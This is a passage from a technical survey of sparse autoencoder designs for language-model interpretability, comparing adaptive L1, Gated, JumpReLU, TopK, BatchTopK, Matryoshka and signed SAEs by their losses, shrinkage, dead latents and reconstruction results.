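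Their measure of this instability is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix of the active latents. For two active latents with cosine similarity ρ, that eigenvalue is 1 − ρ. If their overlap with inactive latents stays the same, raising ρ from 0 to 0.99 makes the measure 100 times larger.

Their remedy combines an adaptive L1 penalty with a small penalty on squared activations:

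½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ wᵢfᵢ + λ₂ Σ fᵢ².

The squared term, taken from the elastic net, keeps the problem from becoming completely unstable. Chaudhry and colleagues compute each weight wᵢ from a running average of the latent's activation, which replaces the first stage of the adaptive Lasso. They divide the average activity of the most active 5% of latents by this running average, take the square root, and limit the result to between 0.01 and 10. They also reset decoder vectors to length one after each step.

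This was compared with TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Model and approximate L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, adaptive | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M, 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
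| Pythia-70M, 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The adaptive SAEs usually had fewer dead latents than the TopK SAEs, but their reconstructions were less accurate in every case, and much less accurate on Llama. The TopK SAEs trained without the extra loss that normally revives dead latents, so the comparison probably overstates how many dead latents a well-tuned TopK SAE would have.

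The remedy doesn't eliminate shrinkage either. On Pythia-70M with an L0 of about 128, the adaptive SAEs scored 0.876 on a measure where higher values mean less shrinkage, compared with 0.954 for TopK. This may be because the weights don't fall far enough. A latent whose activity equals the average for the top 5% has a weight of 1, the same as in ordinary L1. Weights can't reach the lower limit of 0.01 on Pythia-70M, because the top group contains about 205 latents, so none can be more than 205 times as active as the group's average. The smallest possible weight is therefore about 0.07, and most strong latents have a much larger one.

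The running average also depends on how often a latent fires, not just how strongly. If two latents fire equally strongly, but one fires on 10% of tokens and the other on 0.1%, their averages differ by a factor of 100. The rarer latent then has ten times the weight, as long as neither weight reaches a limit. Weight decay can cause the same bias against rare latents. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the more even use of the dictionary to a larger penalty on highly active latents, but their formula gives those latents a smaller one. The improvement must have another cause, which the experiments don't identify.

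### Reproducibility and large activations

Penalising large activations may also have a benefit. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how many of an SAE's 50 most important latents reappear when training starts from a different random seed. With an L1 penalty, 95–100% reappeared in every model. In models where a single direction accounts for at least 93% of the variance, the top 50 latents from TopK and two other designs that don't penalise magnitudes reappeared less often than latents in the dictionary as a whole.

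The paper then added a penalty on magnitudes to Gated SAEs on GPT-2. The share of top latents that reappeared rose from 11% to 98%, while the unexplained variance fell from 0.157 to 0.146 and L0 rose from 56.8 to 59.9. With a weaker penalty, the share was 89% when the penalty's gradient reached only the parameters that set magnitudes, and 10% when it reached only the shared encoder. The improvement therefore seems to come from the pressure on magnitudes. A penalty that is flat for strong latents removes most of that pressure, so it may make the most important latents less reproducible, even if it lets the SAE reconstruct them at the right strength.

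## Separating which latents fire from how strongly

In an SAE, a latent takes part in the reconstruction if its activation is nonzero, and the size of the activation determines how much it contributes. Only the choice of latents needs a sparsity penalty. Gated SAEs therefore penalise a separate score that switches latents on and off, while JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of latents that fire. Both designs largely remove shrinkage, but Gated SAEs still need an extra loss term to stop rescaling from lowering the penalty, and JumpReLU training needs a setting that suits the size of the scores.

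### One cut-off for two purposes

Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a single feature present on half of all inputs. When the feature is absent, the encoder's reading comes from interference and averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the reading averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

A ReLU with its cut-off at 0 outputs the feature's strength correctly, but it also fires on half of the inputs without the feature. With the cut-off at 1, it fires on 16% of those inputs and misses only 2% of the inputs with the feature. But a ReLU outputs how far a reading is above the cut-off, so it now subtracts 1 from every reading that passes, and a scaling factor can't fully undo a subtraction. An activation function that outputs zero below 1 and the full reading above it would avoid the problem.

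### The Gated SAE

A Gated SAE computes two numbers for each latent from one shared reading of the input:

uᵢ = eᵢ · (x − c)

πᵢ = uᵢ + bᵢ

mᵢ = ReLU(exp(rᵢ) uᵢ + b′ᵢ)

The gate score πᵢ determines whether the latent fires, and mᵢ determines how strongly. The activation fᵢ equals mᵢ if πᵢ is positive and zero otherwise. The decoder works as in a standard SAE, with unit-norm decoder vectors.

A Gated SAE uses the same direction eᵢ in both paths, so it needs only two extra numbers per latent, the scale rᵢ and the second offset b′ᵢ. Two separate encoders would add 50% to the SAE's parameters.

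If the loss were the squared error plus λ times the number of open gates, training couldn't adjust the point at which a latent switches on. The number of open gates, like L0, has no useful slope. Neither does the squared error with respect to the gate offset bᵢ, because a small change in bᵢ usually doesn't open or close any gate. The shared direction could still be trained through the magnitude path.

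Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use a loss with three terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(πᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_aux‖²

The first term is the usual squared error. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive gate scores. The third, the auxiliary loss, is the error of a second reconstruction, x̂_aux, which uses the positive gate scores as activations. This loss counteracts the penalty by pushing gates to stay open for latents that help reconstruct the input. Without it, the only gradient on bᵢ would come from the penalty, which always pushes open gates toward closing.

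### Why shrinkage in the gate does little harm

The gate scores shrink as the activations of a standard SAE do. If a latent should contribute g, its gate score is g − λ/2, while its magnitude path has no penalty and outputs g. With λ = 1 and g = 2, the gate score is 1.5 and the activation is 2. The reconstruction uses only the sign of the gate score, so the shrinkage doesn't affect it. This is why Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured a γ close to 1 for Gated SAEs.

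The L1 penalty still affects which latents fire. When λ = 1, a latent that should contribute 0.4 gets no positive gate score. Overlap between latents also changes the gate scores, just as it changes ordinary L1 activations, and the penalty can influence the shared encoder directions.

The auxiliary loss also fixes the scale of the gate scores. Without it, training could lower the penalty by dividing eᵢ and bᵢ by some a greater than 1 and adding log a to rᵢ. The sign of πᵢ would stay the same, and so would mᵢ, because the larger scale in the magnitude path cancels the smaller reading. The reconstruction and L0 would be unchanged, but the penalty would be a times smaller. The auxiliary loss prevents this because gate scores that are too small give a poor x̂_aux. The unit-norm constraint can't prevent it, since the rescaling doesn't change the length of the decoder vectors.

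The auxiliary loss uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its gradient adjusts the gate but not the decoder vectors. Otherwise the decoder would have to suit both the accurate magnitudes and the shrunken gate scores. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze the decoder on GELU-1L, the trade-off between L0 and accuracy got worse.

The result depends on the penalty, though. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues weighted the gate penalty by decoder length and unfroze the decoder in the auxiliary loss, and the trade-off was similar to that of the original design. Unfreezing is probably necessary with the weighted penalty. For a decoder vector of length n, the gate score π settles where πn = g − λ/2. At that point, the penalty pushes n down with a slope of λπ, and the auxiliary loss pushes it up equally. Freezing the decoder in the auxiliary loss would remove the upward push, so the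 decoder vectors would keep getting shorter while the gate scores and magnitudes grew to compensate.

### Fewer active latents at the same accuracy

The auxiliary loss requires a second pass through the decoder, so each training step takes up to 50% more computation. Total training time usually rises by less, because much of it goes to producing or loading the language model's activations. To keep the comparison fair, Rajamanoharan and colleagues made the standard SAEs' dictionaries 50% larger. The table shows pairs of SAEs with similar accuracy from layer 20 of Gemma-7B. Performance recovered is 100% if replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions doesn't affect its predictions, and 0% if the replacement harms them as much as setting the activations to zero.

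| Site | L0 (standard) | Performance recovered (standard) | L0 (Gated) | Performance recovered (Gated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 56.8 | 87.2% | 24.4 | 87.8% |
| Attention output | 97.3 | 92.5% | 55.2 | 92.7% |
| Residual stream | 27.8 | 97.2% | 12.3 | 97.1% |

At many sites, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs. At some sites, part of this advantage comes from failed training runs of the standard SAEs. On the residual stream after layer 27, for example, no standard SAE recovered more than 62% of performance, and at most 3% of their latents were alive. The Gated SAEs there recovered 82–90%, with about 30% of their latents alive.

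The other ablations on GELU-1L made less difference than unfreezing the decoder. Removing the scale rᵢ made the results slightly worse, and so did giving the two paths separate encoder directions. Sharing directions therefore does not seem to hurt the results, even though it exposes the directions to the L1 penalty. The experiment with frozen directions showed that correcting magnitudes alone closes only a small part of the gap to Gated SAEs.

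### From a gate to a threshold

With shared directions, a Gated SAE is equivalent to an SAE with a single encoder and a different activation function. Let zᵢ = exp(rᵢ) uᵢ + b′ᵢ be the score in the magnitude path. The gate is open when uᵢ is greater than −bᵢ, which is the same as zᵢ being greater than

θᵢ = b′ᵢ − exp(rᵢ) bᵢ.

If θᵢ is positive, the latent outputs zᵢ when zᵢ is above this threshold and zero when it is below. This function is called JumpReLU because the output jumps from 0 to θᵢ at the threshold. In the earlier example with λ = 1, setting the gate offset to −½ and both rᵢ and b′ᵢ to zero gives a threshold of ½.

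Taggart's *ProLU* (2024) introduced a similar activation function for SAEs at about the same time. Taggart wanted a latent's activation to double when its feature becomes twice as strong, which an ordinary ReLU with a non-zero offset can't do. Konda, Memisevic and Krueger had used a function with this property in autoencoders in 2015, and Taggart added a trainable threshold for each latent.

The threshold has no useful gradient, so Taggart tried two artificial ones. With both, ProLU gave a better trade-off than ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 or a square-root penalty. But Taggart trained ProLU with L1, which keeps pushing active values down. Taggart suspected that the gains might come from the artificial gradients pointing more directly toward a low L0, rather than from the consistent scaling. Rajamanoharan and colleagues left ProLU out of their later comparisons because Gao and colleagues had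 found its reconstructions less faithful than those of Gated and TopK SAEs.

### Penalising the count directly

JumpReLU SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in July 2024, learn a threshold for each latent and use L0 itself as the penalty:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

Suppose one latent should contribute g. Keeping it on adds a fixed penalty of λ to the loss, and turning it off adds a squared error of g². The loss is therefore lowest when the latent outputs exactly g if g is greater than √λ, and zero otherwise. With λ = 1, a value of 1.2 stays at 1.2 and a value of 0.9 becomes zero. An L1 penalty with the same cut-off would need λ = 2, and would subtract 1 from every value that stayed on. *AbsTopK* (2025) generalises this connection between penalties and activation functions by showing that ReLU and JumpReLU each result from one step of a standard optimisation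 method, applied to a different sparsity penalty.

The count still has no useful slope on a single input. Averaged over many inputs, however, the loss changes smoothly with the threshold, because raising θ slightly turns the latent off on the few inputs whose scores are just above it. The slope of the average loss is

(Δ − λ) p(θ),

where p(θ) is the density of scores at the threshold and Δ is the average increase in squared error from turning the latent off there. If Δ is less than λ, the latent isn't worth its penalty at that score, and training raises the threshold. In the example with one latent, Δ is θ², so the threshold settles at √λ.

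Training estimates this slope from the inputs whose scores fall within a narrow window around the threshold. It uses a straight-through estimator, which computes the output with the real step function and the gradient with an artificial slope. If the window has width ε (the bandwidth), the artificial slope with respect to θ inside the window is −1/ε for the count and −θ/ε for the JumpReLU output. Both slopes are zero outside the window.

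A narrow window contains few inputs, so the estimate is noisy. If only one score in a thousand falls inside it, about four of the 4,096 inputs in a batch contribute. A wide window includes scores farther from the threshold, which biases the estimate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that ε = 0.001 worked well across models and layers after they scaled the inputs to a mean squared length of 1. They also found that the shape of the window made little difference.

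In this setup, the sparsity penalty changes only the thresholds. All the other parameters are trained only to reconstruct the input, so nothing pushes down the magnitudes of active latents. In the discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, a co-author of *Jumping Ahead* reports that results were worse when the other parameters also received artificial gradients, and that replacing L0 with L1 gave a worse trade-off.

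On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs with 131,072 latents reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs at the same L0, and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs. They need no auxiliary loss, so each training step takes less compute than a Gated SAE's. The published comparison covers only this model, although preliminary experiments on Pythia models gave very similar results.

Learned thresholds may adapt too slowly when the scores change. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise to the scores of JumpReLU SAEs trained toward an L0 of 256. At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 122 and 203, because the noise pushed scores below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds.

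### Rescaling scores and thresholds

Shrinking a latent's encoder row and offset by a factor a, and enlarging its decoder vector to compensate, leaves L0 unchanged as long as the latent's threshold shrinks by the same factor. JumpReLU SAEs therefore don't strictly need unit-norm decoder vectors. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that removing this constraint did not change the trade-off between L0 and accuracy, but they did not fully explore the consequences of removing it.

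The gradient estimate does depend on scale, because the window doesn't shrink with the scores. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.1 and the bandwidth is 0.001. The window runs from 0.0995 to 0.1005, so it only includes scores within 0.5% of the threshold. If the scores and threshold are divided by 100, the threshold becomes 0.001 and the window runs from 0.0005 to 0.0015, so it includes scores within 50% of the threshold.

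Dividing the scores by a therefore has the same effect as using a bandwidth a times as wide on the original scores. If training adjusts the logarithm of the threshold, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues do, this is the only change to the threshold's own gradient. The wider bandwidth makes the gradient estimate less noisy but more biased. If the threshold is less than half the bandwidth, the window also includes negative scores. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set these to zero beforehand so that they don't affect the gradient.

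If the inputs become s times larger, the squared error grows by a factor of s² but L0 stays the same, so λ has to grow by a factor of s² and the bandwidth by a factor of s. Published settings differ accordingly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, sets both the initial threshold and the bandwidth to 1.0, a thousand times the values used for Gemma 2 9B.

The thresholds are also hard to compare between SAEs. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that JumpReLU thresholds rose with L0, although a higher threshold should make a latent fire less often. The encoder offsets rose as well, so the higher thresholds may only have compensated for higher scores.

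### Anthropic's version

The SAEs that Conerly and colleagues described in January 2025 use JumpReLU with the tanh penalty covered earlier. For unit-length decoder vectors, that penalty is almost flat above the initial threshold of about 1.1, so it works much like a count of active latents.

Conerly and colleagues also let the artificial gradients reach every parameter, not just the thresholds. The sparsity penalty can therefore change a latent's encoder direction and offset so that its score falls below the threshold. They use a bandwidth of 2 for inputs with an average length of √n, where n is the input dimension. With 4,096-dimensional inputs, that bandwidth is about 30 times as wide relative to input length as the one in *Jumping Ahead*.

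Anthropic's version seems easier to train. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a LessWrong post, reports that the original method took about 2 billion tokens. For more than the first billion, L0 barely fell and raising the penalty coefficient seemed to have no effect. With Anthropic's version, L0 responded to the coefficient without such long training. Anthropic's version also worked on toy models, where the post describes only failed attempts with the original method.

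Scale may partly explain the toy-model failures. *SynthSAEBench* follows the original procedure, with its much larger threshold and bandwidth, and reports good performance and few dead latents on synthetic data. It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from sending gradients to every parameter. A *Jumping Ahead* co-author found that this did worse than sending them only to the thresholds, but Anthropic's version also has a different penalty, a wider window and an extra loss for inactive latents. No published experiment separates the effects of these changes.

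### Attribution across a jump

The jump also causes problems for methods that use gradients to measure how much one part of a network affects another. Integrated gradients, for example, moves an input gradually from a baseline to its actual value and adds up the slopes along the way. For a smooth function, the total equals the change in output.

Suppose the score of a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 1 rises from 0 to 2. The output also rises from 0 to 2, but the slope is 0 until the score reaches 1 and 1 after that, so adding up the slope along the path gives only 1. The missing amount is the jump, which always equals the threshold. Taking more steps along the path wouldn't help, since the slope on either side of the jump doesn't reflect its size. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out this problem for Gated SAEs, and note that researchers had already used integrated gradients with SAEs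 to find circuits.

### Latents that fire on many tokens

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and these latents tend to be harder to interpret. These high-frequency latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary in every SAE that Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 9B. But in a dictionary of 131,072 latents, 0.06% is about 79 latents, which would together add at least 8 to L0.

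Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain in a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind that an L0 penalty controls only the average firing rate. An average L0 of 1 can come from ten latents that each fire on 10% of tokens, or from one that fires on 91% and nine that each fire on 1%. If the frequent latent improves the reconstruction, the penalty does nothing to discourage it.

They therefore added a term that grows with the square of the firing rate. A latent that fires on a fraction p of tokens then incurs a penalty proportional to

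p + p²/p₀,

where p₀ sets the rate at which the squared term takes over. With p₀ = 0.1, the penalty for a latent that fires on 1% of tokens rises by only 10%, but the penalty for one that fires on half of all tokens becomes six times as large. Like L0, this penalty depends only on whether latents fire, so rescaling can't lower it.

The new penalty removed most of the very frequent latents but made reconstructions slightly less accurate at the same L0. Smith and colleagues are unsure whether this is an improvement. Training may only have split each frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret, or the frequent latents may represent something real.

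*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, supports the second possibility. It finds that most of these latents have a partner that points in the opposite direction and never fires at the same time. The individual latents differ between training runs, but together they span much the same set of directions. These findings would make sense if the model uses those directions for quantities that can be positive or negative, which an SAE has to split between two latents because its activations can't be negative.

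### Latents with two signs

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman et al., 2026) lets one latent represent both directions. The latent is off when its gate score lies between two learned thresholds, −δ⁻ and δ⁺. Its activation is positive above δ⁺ and negative below −δ⁻. As in the original Gated SAE, the magnitude path has its own scale, so the distance from zero to the threshold isn't subtracted from the activation.

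The penalty is how far the gate score lies outside the two thresholds. Shrinking the scores and thresholds together would lower the penalty without changing any activation, so this design also depends on an auxiliary loss with a frozen decoder. When Wieciech and colleagues removed that loss, 98% of latents died, L0 fell to about 2, and the share of performance recovered dropped to 27%.

If a fraction p of features come in opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs only 1 − p/2 times as many latents as an unsigned one. Its extra thresholds and scales add few parameters by comparison, so for the 2,048-dimensional activations in these experiments, the signed design saves parameters when p exceeds about 0.3%.

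Wieciech and colleagues compared signed SAEs with 16,384 latents to Gated SAEs with 32,768 at three sites each in the language models Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. At an L0 of 64, the difference in the share of variance explained ranged from −0.008 to +0.022, and the signed SAEs had a far smaller share of dead latents at all six sites.

The halved width overstates the improvement, because most of the larger dictionary's latents were often dead. On SmolLM3-3B's MLP outputs, at equal performance, 83% of the Gated SAE's latents were dead, compared with 0.1% of the signed SAE's, leaving about 5,600 live latents in the Gated SAE and 16,400 in the signed one. At equal width, signed SAEs did better than Gated SAEs on MLP outputs, but on SmolLM3-3B's residual stream they were slightly less accurate and had more dead latents.

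A signed latent's positive and negative activations rarely have opposite meanings. In a blinded audit, Wieciech and colleagues found that judges could seldom name a contrast between them, although changing the latent's activation moved the model's behaviour in both directions. They conclude that the second sign mainly adds capacity. One latent may be storing two unrelated features, which would make it polysemantic.

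Learned thresholds can also make training unstable. With 32,768 latents, some signed SAEs on SmolLM3-3B's residual stream reconstructed the activations much less accurately than a constant vector. The problem began when the thresholds, which were frozen for the first part of training, started to change. Starting with small thresholds and resetting those of dead latents prevented the problem. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar two-sided activation function without a separate gate, and trains its thresholds with a straight-through estimator, as in JumpReLU SAEs.

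## Fixing the number of active latents

A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, so its loss needs no sparsity penalty that training could lower by rescaling or shrinking the activations. Scale still affects which latents are active, because the SAE keeps those with the highest scores. Fixing the number also causes new problems, and later designs solve only some of them.

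### Keeping the k largest scores

The idea dates from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), and Gao and colleagues developed the modern version for language models. The encoder computes a score for each latent,

zᵢ = eᵢ · (x − c),

keeps the k largest scores as activations, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder works as in a standard SAE, and the main loss is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² alone. L0 therefore equals k, as long as the k largest scores are positive, which they almost always are.

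Suppose an active latent with activation f should contribute g. Without an L1 term, the loss is (f − g)², which is lowest at f = g. Shrinking f has no benefit, because the latent counts as one of the k active latents whatever its size. This is consistent with the refitting test, in which refitting did not systematically raise TopK activations.

Rescaling that preserves the reconstruction doesn't lower the loss either. If training divides every encoder row by a and multiplies every decoder vector by a, the same k latents are selected, and the reconstruction and loss stay the same. The gradient of the loss in that direction is therefore zero. The right value of k also doesn't depend on the units of the inputs. If x and c become ten times larger, so do all the scores, and the same latents are selected.

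### How scale affects the selection

Rescaling a single latent is different because it changes that latent's score relative to the others. Suppose k = 1 and two latents have orthogonal, unit-length decoder vectors and accurate scores of 3 and 2. The first latent fires, leaving a squared error of 4. Halving its encoder row and doubling its decoder vector would leave its contribution at length 3 if it fired, but would lower its score to 1.5. The second latent would then fire instead, and the error would rise to 9.

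If the latents' decoder vectors are at right angles and their activations are accurate, turning off latent i adds (fᵢ‖dᵢ‖)² to the squared error, so the best selection keeps the latents with the largest fᵢ‖dᵢ‖. With unit-norm decoder vectors, these are the latents with the largest activations. Gao and colleagues describe the unit-norm constraint as optional for TopK SAEs but kept it because it slightly improved their reconstructions.

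The constraint doesn't fix the scale of the encoder. A latent whose encoder row is too long is selected too often, but it then contributes too much to the reconstruction, and the squared error shortens the row. The squared error lengthens a row that is too short only on inputs where its latent is selected, so it never corrects the row of a latent that is never selected.

When latents overlap, keeping the k highest-scoring ones can also select the wrong set. Suppose the decoder vectors are (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1), and each encoder row equals its decoder vector. For the input (2, 1), the scores are 2, 2.2 and 1. With k = 2, the first two latents are selected, although the first and third would reconstruct the input exactly. Even the best non-negative activations for the selected pair leave a squared error of 0.16. Training can find better encoder rows, but the proof by O'Neill and colleagues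 suggests that a one-step encoder will still select the wrong latents on some inputs.

### Reviving dead latents

TopK selection makes dead latents a serious problem, since a latent outside the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their experiments.

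They use two remedies. The first is to start training with each encoder row parallel to its decoder vector. The second is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which asks dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones have missed. If e = x − x̂ is the remaining error, the SAE takes the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and uses them to build an estimate ê of that error. The full loss is

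‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²,

with α typically 1/32. The extra term adds about 10% to the computation. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, 7% were dead, which is still more than a million.

### Accuracy and scaling

With 32,768 latents, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than ReLU and ProLU SAEs at the same L0, and about as accurately as Gated SAEs. The advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size. On GPT-2, TopK reconstructions also degraded the model's next-token predictions less than the other designs' reconstructions did, even at equal squared error.

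Gao and colleagues also generated simple explanations of latents as patterns of tokens. These explanations covered a share of activations over 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision. The researchers think this is because TopK removes many weak, spurious activations.

Gao and colleagues trained the 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. In smaller runs, the error fell predictably as the number of latents and k increased. At a fixed k, larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error. The fitted formula also includes an error that more latents can't remove, about 20% of the variance at k = 32 and 18% at k = 128. Gao and colleagues suspect that part of each activation vector is unstructured noise, but they don't fully understand this remaining error.

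The largest SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance on a scale where setting the activations to zero counts as 0%. But with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Zeroing these activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this scale.

### What a fixed k costs

A TopK SAE uses as many latents on a simple input as on a complex one. Suppose k = 2, and one input needs a single latent of strength 3 while another needs three orthogonal latents, each of strength 2. The SAE turns on an unnecessary latent for the first input and leaves out a necessary one for the second, which adds 4 to the second input's squared error.

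Researchers also have to choose k before training, and the SAE then works best at that value. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, call this overfitting to the training k. A very large k can change what the latents represent. With k = 512 on GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations, Gao and colleagues found that many latents fired on a large share of tokens. *A is for Absorption* (2024) warns that very small toy SAEs learn the wrong features if k is too large.

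The selection is also discontinuous. If two latents at the cut-off have scores of 1.000 and 1.001, a tiny change in the input can switch which one is kept. If their decoder vectors are at right angles, the reconstruction then jumps by about 1.4.

Bal saw a related instability in training. On the same synthetic model as in the refitting test, the Linux and Windows builds of the same software rounded the last digits of numbers differently. With k = 13, the Linux run recovered 18 of the 22 well-represented features, judged by decoder direction, but 3 of the matching latents never fired when their feature was present. The Windows run recovered 19 features, and 4 of the matching latents never fired when their feature was present. One borderline feature accounts for the difference. With k = 4, the counts were the same on both systems.

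### Sharing the budget across a batch

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces SAEs that fix only the average number of active latents per input. For a batch of n inputs, training keeps the n × k largest activations across the batch. In the example with two inputs, it keeps the four activations 3, 2, 2 and 2, and both reconstructions are exact.

*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference between TopK and BatchTopK in terms of Lagrange multipliers, which act here like a penalty per active latent. TopK implies a different multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK implies a single one for the batch. This makes BatchTopK similar to a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 penalty, except that JumpReLU training sets the multiplier λ, which determines L0, while BatchTopK sets L0, which determines the multiplier.

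Because activations from different inputs now compete, longer inputs tend to get more latents. An input three times as long as another has scores about three times as large. Giving long inputs more latents is right for minimising total squared error, which also gives them more weight, but it doesn't mean that they are more complex. Scaling every input to length one, as Gao and colleagues did for their TopK SAEs, would remove this advantage.

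*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that, after training, an input's active latents shouldn't depend on what else is in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore average the smallest positive activation from each of several batches to get a single threshold θ for all latents. The SAE then works like a JumpReLU SAE.

The threshold θ makes L0 approximate again. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on one set of images and evaluated them on another. An SAE with a target of 140 latents used 152.8 on average. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE with a target of 160 used 150.6. The change of images may explain the overshoot, since θ gives the right average only for data similar to what it was estimated on.

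On GPT-2, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations and preserved the model's predictions better than both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B it again had the lowest reconstruction error, but it preserved predictions better than JumpReLU only at k = 16, the lowest of the three values tested. The number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80, and very few were active on inputs from the special token that marks the start of a text. The experiments did not test whether people could interpret the latents.

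Other results suggest that the flexible budget matters less than the example implies. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov et al., 2025) evaluated a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2 2B once with a threshold and once with exactly 64 active latents per token. The share of variance explained was only 0.0013 higher with the threshold.

Strong but rare latents might also crowd out weaker, more common ones. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) call this an "activation lottery" in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*. They score each latent over the whole batch, then choose the active latents from only the top scorers. On Pythia-160M, some versions of this method identified known concepts better than BatchTopK but reconstructed activations less accurately.

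The evidence for the lottery is weak, though. The main score used by Oozeer and colleagues is the L2 norm of a latent's values over the batch. It favours a latent that fires at strength 100 on 5% of inputs over one that fires at 10 on half of them, because their mean squared values are 500 and 50, but Oozeer and colleagues say it does the reverse. On synthetic data designed to produce the lottery, BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance and the new method did much worse, which they attribute to unstable training.

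### One SAE for many values of k

Balagansky and colleagues remove the need to fix k, the number of active latents, before training. Their HierarchicalTopK SAE reconstructs each input from its strongest latent, then from its strongest two, and so on up to K. Training minimises the average error of these reconstructions. Computing the error at only every eighth value of k worked equally well. With K = 128, one SAE matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for 32, 64 and 128 latents.

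When a TopK or BatchTopK SAE trained with k = 128 runs with a smaller k, many of its latents almost never reach the top k. HierarchicalTopK also has fewer of these almost-dead latents. Its upper limit K still has to suit the data, and selecting a fixed number of latents per token still gives every input the same budget.

Training for several values of k can distort activations, even without a size penalty. Suppose an input is the sum of two unit decoder vectors with a cosine of 0.5, so both activations should be 1. The average of the reconstruction errors with one latent and with both is lowest when the activations are about 1.29 and 0.86. The first activation is too large because the first latent also has to reconstruct the input without the second.

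Jacquier and colleagues instead penalise the scores before selection, in SAEs trained on image models. One version penalises the L1/L2 ratio of the scores, which makes reconstructions less sensitive to a change in k after training. The other applies an L1 penalty only to the scores that are not selected. Both versions apply only to latents selected at least once in the batch, since the penalty would otherwise push unused latents further toward zero. The ratio penalty still tended to increase the number of dead latents, from 22 to 49 out of 8,192 in one case.

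The L1 version made the images that activate a latent more alike, but it could bring back some shrinkage, because lowering a latent's encoder offset reduces the penalty on inputs where the latent isn't selected to be active but also reduces its activation on inputs where it is. Reconstruction accuracy stayed about the same, although Jacquier and colleagues chose the penalty's strength partly to ensure this.

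Matryoshka SAEs nest dictionaries instead of values of k. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), the first m₁ latents must reconstruct the input on their own, as must the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. This encourages the early latents to represent general features, with the aim of reducing absorption, where a general latent stops firing on some inputs because a more specific latent fires instead. *A is for Absorption* shows that BatchTopK SAEs also have this problem, since absorption frees up places among the fixed number of active latents.

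Stępień and colleagues compared four designs on Gemma-2-2B, including their own SoftSAE, which chooses k separately for each input.

| Design | Target k | L0 | Variance explained | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 40 | 40.0 | 0.857 | 0.275 |
| BatchTopK | 40 | 38.3 | 0.857 | 0.267 |
| Matryoshka | 40 | 37.2 | 0.845 | 0.056 |
| SoftSAE | 40 | 36.7 | 0.846 | 0.226 |
| TopK | 80 | 80.0 | 0.882 | 0.159 |
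| BatchTopK | 80 | 75.6 | 0.882 | 0.116 |
| Matryoshka | 80 | 75.0 | 0.869 | 0.015 |
| SoftSAE | 80 | 74.4 | 0.874 | 0.093 |

Matryoshka training greatly reduces absorption but makes reconstructions slightly less accurate. Researchers still have to choose an average k, as well as the sizes of the nested dictionaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the same useful features may not reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

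### Choosing k for each input

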